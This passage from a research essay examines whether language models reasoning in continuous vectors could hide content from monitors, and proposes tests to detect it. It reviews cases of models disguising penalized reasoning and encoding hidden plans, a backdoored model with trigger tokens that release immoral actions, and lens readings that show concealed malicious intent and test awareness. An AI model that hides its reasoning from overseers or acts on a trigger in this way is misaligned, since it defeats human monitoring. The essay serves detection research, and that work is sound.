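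In the example, the penalty leaves existing content in place. Content moves into the dark space only if the task loss pushes it there. Suppose the next step needs a signal of a certain total strength and responds equally to every direction, and the penalty grows with the square of each logit change. The penalty is then smallest when the signal is spread in proportion to 1/σ(i)². In the toy model, nearly all of it would end up in the third coordinate. With the singular values that Xu measured in real models, the dark space would carry roughly 12% to 15% of the signal, compared with 5% if spread evenly. This estimate treats all dark directions alike, but the few with near-zero singular values in the Qwen models would receive much more. A penalty on all the logits therefore shifts the signal toward dark directions, but in most models only moderately.

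A penalty on a list of words leaves far more room to hide a plan. The logits of 70 forbidden tokens depend on at most 70 directions of h. In GPT-2, the penalty leaves the other 698 directions unconstrained, whether or not they are dark. The plan could therefore move to synonyms, or to a pattern across thousands of logits that no reader can interpret.

The argument assumes that the forbidden content helps with the task, since otherwise the model could drop it without performing worse. It also assumes that the model has no easier way to get the same information, such as working it out again from the prompt. Finally, the model's layers need enough capacity to write the hidden signal and read it separately from the visible component, and training must last long enough for them to learn this.

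The argument could also fail because an optimizer adjusts shared weights instead of editing each vector separately. If one neuron writes both "delete" and the dark signal that goes with it, suppressing that neuron removes both. If the decoder responded to every direction, the penalty would also act on the dark ones, because its gradient would no longer shrink along them.

### Penalties on written reasoning

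The closest evidence comes from models that reason in text. Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model stopped writing about the behaviour the monitor penalized but continued to misbehave. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) argues that this experiment did not show that the model still used its written text for the reasoning it had suppressed.

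In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that can happen to penalized reasoning. The text may become useless to the model. The model may reason in its hidden states, using the extra steps but not the particular words. Or the words may carry the same information in encoded form. With continuous thoughts, the last two possibilities merge, because the next step receives the hidden state itself.

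Researchers looking for disguised reasoning trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalizing words the reasoning would normally need. In one task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up, and in the successful runs it replaced the forbidden words with arbitrary letters. When the researchers forced the model to begin its reasoning with a fixed letter, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. Forcing the same opening without a letter had no effect. The model was therefore using the disguised text to reach its answers.

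In a multiplication task, the model replaced a forbidden symbol with one of similar meaning. The researchers extended the list of forbidden strings twice, eventually to about 70 entries, and the model found another substitute each time. In a third task, it learned to disguise people's names and did the same with names that were not in its training data.

The monitor in these experiments only searched for particular strings. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible, and a person could have followed most of it. The results are good evidence that a penalty can move useful content just outside what the monitor checks, but weaker evidence that models can hide that content from a capable reader.

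### Sending a secret is easier than thinking in secret

Schulz and colleagues compared three skills. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it was given inside ordinary text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in an unreadable format, without disguising the reasoning as ordinary text. In steganographic reasoning, which combines the two, the model solves one problem step by step inside text that appears to be about another.

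A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained on each skill by reinforcement learning, learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. On steganographic reasoning, it encoded only 69% of the hidden values correctly after 760 steps, when guessing would give 50%. It usually got the first value right, but was close to chance from the third onwards. Apparently it worked out the first values without writing anything down, and never learned to read back the values it had hidden.

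Supervised training on finished examples worked better. Several models learned steganographic reasoning this way, but learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning messaging, and other models did not learn it within the training budget.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) found the same gap by prompting models without training them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could hide short number sequences it was given, with up to 92% of the numbers correct. But when newer Anthropic and OpenAI models had to solve a hidden problem while answering an unrelated question, no combination of model and problem type succeeded in more than 11% of cases, and most never succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the model got the hidden answer right, a monitor didn't catch it, and the model couldn't solve the same problem either directly or after writing 400 full stops.

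The full stops worked better than hidden writing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with full stops that it did not solve with hidden writing, and none the other way round. A row of full stops carries no message, so any benefit must come from the extra computation in the hidden states. A continuous thought also provides extra computation, and its vector can pass the result on.

One exception in the study by Schulz and colleagues suggests why hiding reasoning in text is difficult. When the visible task was to try out arbitrary ways to pack items into a bag, the model learned steganographic reasoning within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. A larger model learned it even when the researchers rewarded only the final answer. Their untested explanation is that steganographic reasoning normally requires too much in one pass through the network: decoding the last hidden value, updating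 it, encoding the result, and continuing a plausible text. Arbitrary choices would make the last part almost effortless.

If it is correct, most of the difficulty should disappear with continuous thoughts. The next step receives the vector directly, so the model doesn't have to turn a value into words and back. The model also doesn't need to write cover text if a penalty only forbids certain words. Training also gives a gradient for every entry of the thought instead of one score per attempt, so it is more like the supervised training that eventually worked in text.

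Some of the difficulty would return if the developer rewarded thoughts for decoding to a convincing solution. The vector has room for both the displayed steps and the hidden ones, but the layers would have to compute both in the same pass. Models have also shown little sign yet of being able to do this much with continuous thoughts, since the models tested so far depend on them mainly for simple arithmetic.

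### Vectors trained to resemble a target

A developer can also reward thoughts for resembling something a person understands. For example, some models that answer questions about images are trained to produce vectors close to the embedding of the relevant part of the image. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five versions of such a model that differed in how the vectors were supervised. The versions whose vectors were most like their targets gave the worst answers. The closest version had a cosine similarity of 0.78 and an accuracy of 57% on a visual search test, compared with 0.56 and 70% for the standard version.

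At test time, the researchers then replaced the vectors with zeros, added noise to them, or swapped in vectors from another question. Accuracy on the search test changed by at most about four points, and in one version every change improved it by two to four points. They also trained probes to predict the model's answer. In the standard version, a probe was right 69% of the time on the hidden state from which the model writes its answer, but only 33% of the time on the last supervised vector. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the supervision affected accuracy by changing the model's shared weights, while the answer mostly bypassed the vectors.

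This is a different result from the one that the penalty argument predicts. A cosine similarity of 0.78 leaves a component at right angles to the target that is 63% as long as the whole vector, so there was plenty of space for hidden content. But the replacements changed that component too, with little effect, so the vectors probably contained nothing important that the supervision had missed. The useful computation was elsewhere in the network. (As in the earlier MMLU test, individual answers may still have changed.)

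The experiment also can't show that supervision caused the computation to move out of the vectors. In one version, the researchers switched off the similarity loss partway through training, and the model still made little use of its vectors.

### Thoughts with their own decoder

Several groups train a decoder to turn each thought into text, which addresses the weakness of vocabulary projection more directly. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a second language model that receives a single thought and has to write the corresponding step of the solution. The loss is

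L_step = −Σ log p(step k | thought k)

and its gradient passes through the decoder into the thought. The decoder takes the whole vector as an input, so it can learn to respond to any direction, including those that W nearly erases. Adding it raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 version of Coconut on grade-school maths from 36.6% to 44.8%. The developers discard the decoder after training, though it could also serve as a reader.

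This loss ensures that a thought contains the step, but doesn't limit what else it contains. In terms of information theory,

I(thought; step) ≥ H(step) − L_step

where L_step is the average loss per step, H is the uncertainty about the step without the thought, and I is the information that the thought provides about it. A low loss guarantees a high I. A thought in Carmen's problem could satisfy it completely by encoding "10 × 3 = 30" and still have room for something unrelated.

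The model's answer may also not depend on the step that its thought encodes. Cui and colleagues added very strong noise to the thoughts of a CODI model trained with SIM-CoT. Its accuracy barely changed on ProsQA and fell on arithmetic, though not to zero, so decoder supervision evidently doesn't remove every shortcut.

Other designs differ in how the decoder relates to the model. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to reason in vectors and then explain them without seeing the question. The model can't solve the problem again when it explains, unless the thoughts also contain the question. But the same weights produce the thoughts and the explanation, so a penalty on the explanation might change how the model explains its thoughts without changing the thoughts.

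*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate decoder to write the next step from the current thought. An additional loss trains the decoder's hidden states to point in the same direction as the thoughts. In the paper's formula, the gradient of this loss stops at the thought, so the loss constrains the thoughts only indirectly.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) avoids continuous vectors by choosing each latent token from a fixed codebook. The next step and the decoder then receive the same token, so the next step gets no continuous information that the decoder lacks. The decoder could still translate the token incorrectly.

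Ouali and colleagues go furthest in tying thoughts to text. One network compresses a written solution into eight vectors, another turns such vectors back into text, and the reasoning model learns to generate the vectors from the question alone. In a second stage of training, the model generates several thoughts for each new question, and the researchers keep those whose decoded text ends in the right answer. They convert that text back into vectors to use as training targets. This removes anything the text didn't contain, which ought to discourage hidden content. But the second stage also trains the model to answer correctly from its own thoughts, and the gradient for this goal passes directly through the vectors, so it could still reward hidden content.

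The table compares the model after each stage. Each problem has a twin, a copy with one number changed. The clean follow rate is how often the model gives the twin's answer when it receives the twin's thought, counting only pairs where it can solve both problems.

| Measure | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy with another question's thought | 5.9% | 21.6% |
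| Clean follow rate | 91.4% | 76.1% |
| Decoded text shows all intermediate results in order | 46.0% | 48.6% |

After the second stage, the thoughts were slightly easier to read and the answers were better. But the answers depended less on the thoughts, which the readability score alone would not have shown. The model had probably learned to rely more on the question. Hidden content is an unlikely reason, because the researchers transplanted whole vectors and any hidden content would have moved with them.

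This decoder can also miss information. Ouali and colleagues trained it to tolerate errors, so that a slightly wrong vector still decodes to a sensible solution. That improved accuracy, but many different vectors now decode to the same solution, and the reasoning model could still respond to the differences between them.

### The closest experiment to a penalty on decoded thoughts

There appears to be no published experiment that penalizes continuous thoughts for decoding to unwanted content and then checks whether the content is still there. The nearest is a robotics system. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, start with a teacher model that writes several chains of reasoning for the same task, and pick the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. A student model produces six continuous thoughts, which a small language model called the verbalizer turns into text. For any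 text t, let

a(t) = log p(t | thoughts) − log p(t)

which measures how much the thoughts raise the verbalizer's probability of writing t. The student's loss is then

L_verb = −log S(0.1 · [a(good) − a(bad)])

where S is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore moves the thoughts towards vectors that make the good reasoning likelier and the bad reasoning less likely. For this part of training, the researchers freeze the verbalizer, so only the student can change.

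Leaving out this loss lowered the average score on three tests of reasoning about physical tasks from 52.8 to 48.5. So rewarding good decoded reasoning can improve performance, but the comparison measures only task scores and can't show whether any of the bad reasoning survived in the vectors. The experiment also lacks the conflict between penalty and reward that the penalty argument needs. Reasoning counted as bad because it earned a low reward, so the reward didn't favor keeping it. Penalizing a plan that earns a high reward would be a much harder test.

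Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that these errors don't affect the robot, because its actions depend on the vectors and not on the text. This is a problem for anyone using the text to monitor the robot, since the text can be wrong without any change in the robot's actions.

### Reasons to expect thoughts to stay readable

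The opposing case starts with Coconut, many of whose thoughts are readable even though nobody trained them to be. Models that learned language first may keep using it because nothing rewards the training needed to change a working representation. Natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes a hidden state in English and a second reconstructs the state from the description, offer some support for this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the state. The descriptions stay fluent because training begins with a warm start in ordinary English and penalizes drifting from it.

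Starting from a good point can keep text fluent even when the objective doesn't reward readability, at least with a penalty for moving away from that point. Coconut has no such penalty on its thoughts. Fluent descriptions can also be inaccurate, so this result is better evidence that the wording will stay normal than that it will stay informative.

Moving far from language may also hurt the model's performance. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of thoughts in Coconut to five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical and drifted away from the token embeddings, and they decoded almost entirely to numbers, without the plus and minus signs. In this case, the less readable vectors held less useful reasoning. But the penalty argument doesn't require a thought to drift that far, because its visible component could stay close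 to ordinary tokens while the rest changed.

Developers can also weaken the incentive to hide reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, advises them in a January 2026 issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability not to train reasoning to "look nice" where they can avoid it. Without a penalty, a thought that decodes to "delete" doesn't lower the model's reward. The brief allows exceptions, such as rewarding individual reasoning steps if that improves safety overall. It also advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Skaf and colleagues add that companies that show reasoning to users have a commercial motive to make it presentable. That motive is weaker for vectors that users never see, but would grow if a product displayed the decoded text.

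### An experiment that could test the argument

Skaf and colleagues showed that a model penalized for certain content in its written reasoning disguised that content and kept using it. For continuous thoughts, the algebra shows only that a penalty on decoded tokens affects some directions of the vector more than others. The claim that useful content would move to the less affected directions is an inference.

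GPT-2 would be large enough for a first test. Researchers could train Coconut on arithmetic as usual, then penalize any thought whose top ten tokens include the intermediate result it normally shows. As a control, they would penalize equally common numbers unrelated to the problem. If accuracy fell to the model's level without thoughts, the model would have found no other way to use the result.

If accuracy held up, the researchers could transplant thoughts between twin problems. If the answers changed to match the twin's, the result would still be in the vectors, and swapping only the dark component would show whether it had moved there. If the answers didn't change, the model would be producing them without relying on its thoughts, as the image models did. The researchers could also repeat the training with a penalty on a trained decoder's output instead of the top ten tokens. This would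 test the argument's central prediction that less of the content should survive when the reader responds to every direction.

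## Detection: how concealed content could be found

To check a detection method, researchers need a model they know has hidden reasoning. Otherwise, a clean result could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the method missed it. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) built such a model by training Coconut to reason immorally in its thoughts while still choosing a moral action. This appears to be the only published experiment that plants misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts.

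### A model with planted reasoning

Ramjee built the MoralChain dataset from 12,000 short social situations, each with a norm, a moral action and an immoral one. For every situation, GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning, one moral and one immoral. The moral reasoning considers the norm and ends with the moral action. The immoral reasoning considers deception and other harmful options, but can end with either action.

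To control which reasoning the model used, Ramjee added two tokens, T and O, that could appear in the prompt. T turns on the immoral reasoning, and O lets it affect the action. The last column of the table shows how the trained model behaved on 1,000 new situations.

| Condition | Tokens in prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Share of training data | Moral actions in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
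| Baseline | none | moral | moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Armed | T | immoral | moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Control | O | moral | moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Release | T and O | immoral | immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

The model was the smallest GPT-2, trained with Coconut's stages and two thoughts per written step. GPT-4o judged the actions and matched the known labels about 92% of the time. Someone who saw only the actions could hardly tell the armed model from the baseline.

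Ramjee then trained a linear probe on each of six thoughts to tell release from control, where the actions differ, and tested whether the same probe could tell armed from baseline, where the actions are nearly always the same. The first thought's probe was right 89.4% of the time on this test, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell steadily over the later thoughts, to 58.3% on the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning the immoral action and then suppressing it, and recommends that monitors concentrate on the early thoughts.

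A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects only a trace of T, which might fade over later thoughts. The probe can't rely on O, which appears in both training conditions and in neither test condition, but T appears in exactly one condition of each pair, so detecting T would work just as well. A second arming token, trained in the same way as T, could distinguish between the explanations, because a probe trained on one token and tested on the other couldn't succeed by detecting the token itself.

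The experiment also doesn't establish that the thoughts cause the harmful actions, because Ramjee did not alter the thoughts to see whether the actions changed. Ramjee argues that they do cause them, since O is harmless alone and harmful with T. But the model can attend to both tokens in the prompt when it chooses an action, and Coconut on GPT-2 can solve logic puzzles just as well without its thoughts.

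The study also does not report which tokens the armed thoughts decode to. If "lie" and "steal" were in the top ten, reading the decoded tokens would have caught the plan. It is also unknown whether the probe's signal lay in the dark space. A follow-up could train separate probes on the top ten logits, the visible component and the dark component, which has about 38 dimensions in this model. A probe on 38 random directions would show how much a probe can detect from any part of the vector that small. Ramjee has released the dataset and code, so this follow-up would be easy to run.

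Ramjee acknowledges that results could differ for larger models, other architectures and misalignment that nobody deliberately trained in. The last case is the hardest for a monitor, because the probe learned from labelled examples of the harmful condition, and a developer worried about an unknown plan has no such examples.

### Measuring how much of a thought is dark

The cheapest check that needs no labels is to measure how much of a thought lies in the dark space. The dark matter ratio does this for ordinary hidden states. For continuous thoughts, a better version would first subtract h̄, the average thought at the same position over many problems:

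dark share = ‖V_darkᵀ(h − h̄)‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

This is a proposal. Without the subtraction, the result could mostly describe a vector shared by every thought. Kshirsagar's chess model, for example, produces almost the same thoughts for every board. A share of about 5% would mean the differences between problems are spread evenly over all directions. A developer could track the share during training and investigate if it rose.

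Like the ratio, the dark share doesn't measure content. If thoughts A = (3, 1, 5) and B = (3, 1, −5) in the toy model were equally common, their average would be (3, 1, 0), and both would have a dark share of 100% despite carrying opposite signals. A high share could also come from the neurons that regulate confidence. A short message could leave the share low, since a single yes or no needs only one direction. Content in the many ordinary directions that the top ten tokens don't reflect wouldn't raise the share.

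### Replacing a thought with its decoded version

A round-trip test checks whether the decoded tokens contain everything the model needs. The researcher decodes a thought into tokens, builds a new vector from those tokens alone, and passes it to the next step in place of the original thought. The model then computes the remaining thoughts and the answer as usual. If the answers stay the same across many problems, the model didn't need whatever the tokens left out. For Coconut and CODI, this test is also a proposal.

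The result depends on how the researcher builds the new vector. The crudest choice is the embedding of the top token. A fuller reading consists of the top ten tokens and their logits. If R holds the ten matching rows of the unembedding matrix, the shortest vector with the same ten logits is

ĥ = Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹R h

which the researcher would rescale to the length of h. In CODI, the new vector should enter before the small network between thoughts, because that is where the decoded vector comes from.

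In the toy model, if the reading uses the top two tokens, A becomes about (3.02, 0.98, 0.01) and B becomes (2.98, 1.02, 0.01) before rescaling. The unit in the next layer, which output 5 for A and 0 for B, now outputs 0.01 for both. The test would detect the missing content in A but pass B, because B's signal is that the unit stays off. The test would therefore need many problems to include enough cases like A.

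A failed round trip is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a thought in Carmen's problem holds 30, 20 and 300 as candidates, replacing it with the embedding of "30" may change the answer. That failure would be evidence only of a harmless superposition, because all three candidates are in the full list.

The new vector might also fail because it is unlike the vectors the model was trained on. *CALR* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model whose latent vectors derive from images of written reasoning. Removing or randomizing the vectors lowered accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 42%, and replacing them with one constant vector left it at 43%. The model needed vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, but nothing specific to the problem. A round trip that produced unfamiliar vectors would therefore sharply lower such a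 model's accuracy, even though the original vectors held no hidden message.

### Swapping the unread part between problems

A dark swap replaces the dark component of one problem's thought with the dark component of another's. This avoids some of the ambiguity because both parts of the resulting vector come from real thoughts. It is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have published one for continuous thoughts.

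The swap would work best with pairs of problems that differ in a single fact. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) shows a way to build such pairs. The study made a partner for each graph puzzle by exchanging the destinations of two links at the same depth, one on the path to the solution and one on a misleading path. It then transplanted thoughts between the two puzzles and counted how often the answer changed to the partner's. By varying the depth of the exchanged links, it also tested which thoughts handled which part of the path. In one of its designs, the results suggested a search that moves along the path, though a single thought covered more than one link. The study transplanted whole thoughts, so its results can't separate the effects of readable and unreadable content, but the same pairs would suit a dark swap.

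A swap limited to the dark space would miss content in the other unread directions. The broader alternative is to keep only what the token lists capture. Let h(1) and h(2) be the thoughts from the two problems, let R now hold the rows for the top ten tokens of both, and let P = Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹R. The new thought is

h_new = P h(1) + (I − P) h(2)

All twenty tokens keep the logits they had in problem 1, and rescaling the new thought to the original length multiplies them all by the same factor. Problem 2's tokens have to be included, because otherwise its numbers would appear in the new list. The researcher would still have to check that no other token had risen into the top ten. In GPT-2 this swap replaces 748 of the 768 dimensions, so it is far more sensitive than a dark swap. It locates the content less precisely, but a later dark swap could narrow down the location.

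MoralChain would make a good first test. A researcher would run the model in the control condition, with O in the prompt but not T, and insert the unread part of its thoughts from the release condition. If the model then chose immoral actions, the instruction must have come from the inserted vectors, since the prompt lacks T. That result would also resolve the earlier doubt about whether the thoughts affect the model's choices.

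A swap can show no effect even when hidden content exists. The model may store the same information in both components, or work it out again from the prompt. A swap also can't reveal content that is the same in both problems, such as a standing plan to delete any test that fails. The researcher may also have changed too few directions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that in looped models such as Huginn, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. The gradient subspace that Aswal and colleagues computed could help researchers choose directions that normally influence the answer.

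### The Jacobian lens

Swaps can show that unread content exists, but not what it means. One way to find out is to use a better reader than vocabulary projection. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens at Anthropic to show what a hidden state makes a model likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the hidden state there affects the last layer's output at the same position and every later one. They averaged these effects over positions and a thousand texts to get a matrix J(ℓ), and then read the hidden state as

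lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Vocabulary projection is the same calculation without J(ℓ). Including J(ℓ) can reveal a direction that W alone would nearly erase, provided later layers turn that direction into words. The researchers could also swap the amounts of two words in a hidden state, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the output changed accordingly.

The lens has already revealed intentions that models didn't state. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In another, trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, it showed "reward" and "bias". In some safety tests, it revealed that a model recognized the situation as fake, and removing that recognition could make the model behave maliciously. These models write their reasoning as tokens, so the results show what a better decoding method can find in hidden states,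 but don't yet show what it can find in continuous thoughts.

Applying the lens unchanged to a Coconut thought would give the same reading as vocabulary projection. The thought is the last layer's output, which in an ordinary model influences later positions only through the sampled token. No derivative passes through that token, so J(ℓ) for the last layer is a multiple of the identity matrix. To benefit from the lens, researchers would have to read the middle layers while they process the thought at the next position, or recompute the averages with gradients passing through the thoughts.

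Wang and Reid's results show how much the second choice matters. Ouro, one of their two looped models, passes its text through the same 48 layers four times. When they aimed the lens at the final output, it showed only punctuation in the first three passes. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each pass, meaningful words appeared from the second pass on. In Huginn, the other looped model, a lens worked only over about two repetitions of the loop. Similarly, a lens aimed at the final answer might show nothing in a thought several steps earlier, even though the next thought uses it.

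Because the lens averages over contexts, it can also miss directions whose effects vary between them. If a direction makes the word "delete" likelier in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens doesn't show it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the lens favours directions whose effects are strong and consistent. The effects of a private code that changed with the context would be neither strong nor consistent. The lens can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this limitation as inherited from earlier lenses.

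The lens's readings also need a causal check. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaced three parts of an ordinary model's computation, one at a time, with those from a different prompt. All three replacements moved the lens reading by nearly the same amount (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), but they moved the model's choice by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. The change in the reading was therefore a poor guide to the change in behaviour. When Kshirsagar applied the lens to the chess model's continuous thoughts, the readings were close to noise and similar for every board. That fits the finding that replacing those thoughts had no measurable effect on how often the model played legal moves.

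### Passing on only what the lens can label

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, use the Jacobian lens to decide what one reasoning step passes to the next. After each step, they approximate the hidden state h as a sum of the lens's directions, one per vocabulary token, with as few nonzero weights as possible:

minimize ½‖h − Da‖² + λ₁ Σ a(k) + (λ₂/2) Σ a(k)², with every a(k) ≥ 0

The columns of D are the token directions, and a holds their weights. The method keeps a, discards the remainder h − Da, and rebuilds a vector from a at an earlier layer for the next step. Each step can still compute with the full hidden state, but anything the weights don't capture is lost before the next step.

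This loss didn't reduce accuracy. With the language model left unchanged, the method averaged 47.9% on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for Coconut and 47.5% for the best other method that reasons in vectors. On ProsQA it scored 88.8%, compared with 84.0% for passing the full vector and 79.0% for turning each step into words and back. So apparently the models don't need the discarded remainder, at least on these tasks, but passing on only words loses something useful.

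Someone reading J-CoT's weights would see everything that passes between steps, which isn't true of Coconut, but it's less clear whether they would understand it. The method passes eight sets of weights per step, and a label such as "blue" only names the direction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues don't assign meanings to the labels or test whether changing one has the effect its name suggests. Limiting each set to six weights lowered the average on four benchmarks only from 53.9% to 53.0%. With that limit, a person could inspect the whole state as a list of 48 labelled numbers. Those numbers could still hold a code, but it would have to fit in much less space.

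### Decoders that answer questions

A list of tokens doesn't show whether 30 is a result, a guess or a number to subtract. LatentQA and similar methods, often called activation oracles, therefore fine-tune a language model to read another model's hidden states and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, a personal blog post, describes an attempt to do this for continuous thoughts. The project is called Coconut oracle, but its subject was a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B that solves grade-school maths.

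The main difficulty was finding training questions with known answers. The project settled on predicting how much deleting a thought would change the final answer, predicting the final answer early, and reconstructing the prompt. The resulting oracle's explanations were "mostly coherent but wrong", according to the research notes. When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle replied 72, the final answer. The notes suggest that it learned to predict answers because every training task involved them, and never learned what the individual steps do.

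A fluent but wrong answer from an oracle may be worse than an unreadable list of tokens, because the error is harder to notice. Planted content would provide better training questions because the researcher knows the answers, such as whether a thought in MoralChain came from an armed prompt, or which number changed between twin arithmetic problems. The researcher would then test the oracle on kinds of planted content it hadn't trained on. To check that the oracle isn't guessing, the researcher could give it thoughts from a different problem, which should change its answers.

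The notes also give a reason for optimism. A model can easily write misleading text, but it probably has less control over how an oracle interprets its vectors, since it never receives a readable version of them. This seems right as long as nobody trains the model against the oracle. If a developer penalized thoughts that an oracle flagged as suspicious, gradients could pass from the oracle into the thoughts, and the model would learn to influence the oracle's readings.

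### Comparing what the model and a reader can use

A reader may miss a great deal that doesn't matter, so it would help to measure how much of the missing content is useful. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) develops such a measure for written reasoning. Earlier tests for steganography compare text with innocent text, but nobody has a reliable sample of innocent reasoning. The paper instead measures how much the text helps those who read it.

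It compares two models of similar ability. The receiver may know a hidden code, and the sentinel doesn't. Both perform a task with and without the text Z, and the usable information is the improvement that Z brings:

I(Z) = best score with Z − best score without Z

gap = I_receiver(Z) − I_sentinel(Z)

Dividing the gap by I_receiver gives the normalized gap, which is the fraction of the useful information that only the receiver can use. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to track coin flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 points but raised the accuracy of a model that didn't know the code by only about 4 points, so the normalized gap was 0.92. The normalized gap was 0.29 for a model that knew half of the code words.

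The gap is also close to zero when anyone can read the code. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and signal the decision through the summary's tone. An untrained copy predicted the decision from the summaries just as accurately, so the method had no hidden information to measure.

Adapting this to continuous thoughts is again a proposal. The receiver would be the model itself, continuing from its own thoughts. A separate sentinel couldn't take those vectors as input, so it would get the stated reading instead, such as ten tokens and their logits per thought. Suppose the model solves 40% of problems with its thoughts and 25% without, while the sentinel solves 35% with the reading and 25% without. The thoughts raise the model's accuracy by 15 points and the reading raises the sentinel's by 10, so a third of the useful information doesn't reach the sentinel.

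The measure works only if the thoughts improve the model's performance. If a model scores about the same without them, as one version of Coconut did, there is no useful information to divide between the model and a reader. The sentinel also has to be comparable to the model. If it had never practised using lists of decoded tokens, the effect of its inexperience would be mistaken for information hidden in the vectors. In the coin experiment, the gap shrank when the sentinel could think for longer, because it worked out the code more often.

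The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in written solutions with a simple cipher that left the digits alone. The gap was nearly zero when the task was to give the answer, but large when the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being tested. An audit of a coding agent should therefore check whether the agent is about to delete tests, not only whether its code will work. The measure would also miss content that takes effect only after the period the audit covers, as in an armed MoralChain model, which behaves well until O appears.

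### Telling concealment from harmless superposition

A failed round trip and a positive gap can both result from an ordinary loss of detail rather than concealment. Tests of written reasoning have the same problem. To look for hidden codes in its models' text, Anthropic has another model paraphrase the text, then trains one copy of a base model on the original and another on the paraphrase. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have carried a code. Anwar and colleagues object that the paraphrase may have dropped a legitimate step, and that some codes survive paraphrasing. Decoding a thought into tokens can also drop a legitimate step or preserve a code.

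Several tests together can rule out more explanations than any single test. If the answer changes when a researcher replaces a thought with its top token, the next two tests should separate the possible causes.

| Cause of the change | Replace the thought with ten tokens and their logits | Swap the unread part with a partner problem |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of listed candidates | Answer recovers | Answer stays the same |
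| Unfamiliar input | Answer may still be wrong | Answer does not move towards the partner's |
| Content that the tokens don't show | Answer is still wrong | Answer moves towards the partner's |

If recovering the answer takes a list of twenty or fifty tokens, the thought held a wider superposition than the first list could show. These tests cannot distinguish a superposition stored in a form that no list can show from other unread content.

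A researcher could interpret the unread content with a Jacobian lens adapted to the model or a decoder trained on planted examples, then confirm the interpretation by editing the vector. If the decoder outputs "subtract", reversing that part of the thought should make the model add. In arithmetic, the researcher can also use forward chaining to check the visible numbers by changing the question.

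Even this would show only that the model uses information missing from its decoded tokens. Harmless information, such as a note that Carmen has finished the crosswords, would pass every test. To show concealment, the decoded tokens would also have to mislead a capable reader about what the model will do. The decision-theoretic measure can test this with a question about the harmful act. If the sentinel predicted worse with the tokens than without them, that would be stronger evidence of concealment than if it learned nothing from them.

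To show that training pressure caused the mismatch, researchers could compare two copies of a model trained identically except that one was penalized for suspicious tokens. If the plan appeared in the unpenalized copy's tokens, while the penalized copy carried it only in the unread part and still acted on it, concealment would be the best explanation. Outsiders who have only the finished weights can't make this comparison. The developer could approximate it by comparing saved versions from before and after the penalty, though these would also differ in anything else the model learned in between.

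## What is known about deployed models

Most models in these experiments are small and open to inspection, but companies publish little about the design of their most capable systems. The main public dispute about unwritten reasoning in such a system concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two days before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique improved the model's performance but made less of its reasoning visible. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the outlet that the technique was recurrent depth.

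### Repeating layers before writing a token

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs a vector through the same group of layers more than once before it writes a token. If a 60-layer model loops through all its layers twice, the output of the sixtieth layer goes back into the first layer at the same position, and the model draws a token only after the second pass. The model gets 120 layers of computation per token from the weights of 60, so a company can get more performance out of a smaller model. Huginn, whose hidden states proved hard to read, works this way. Kahn reports that OpenAI loops only part of the network in Astra.

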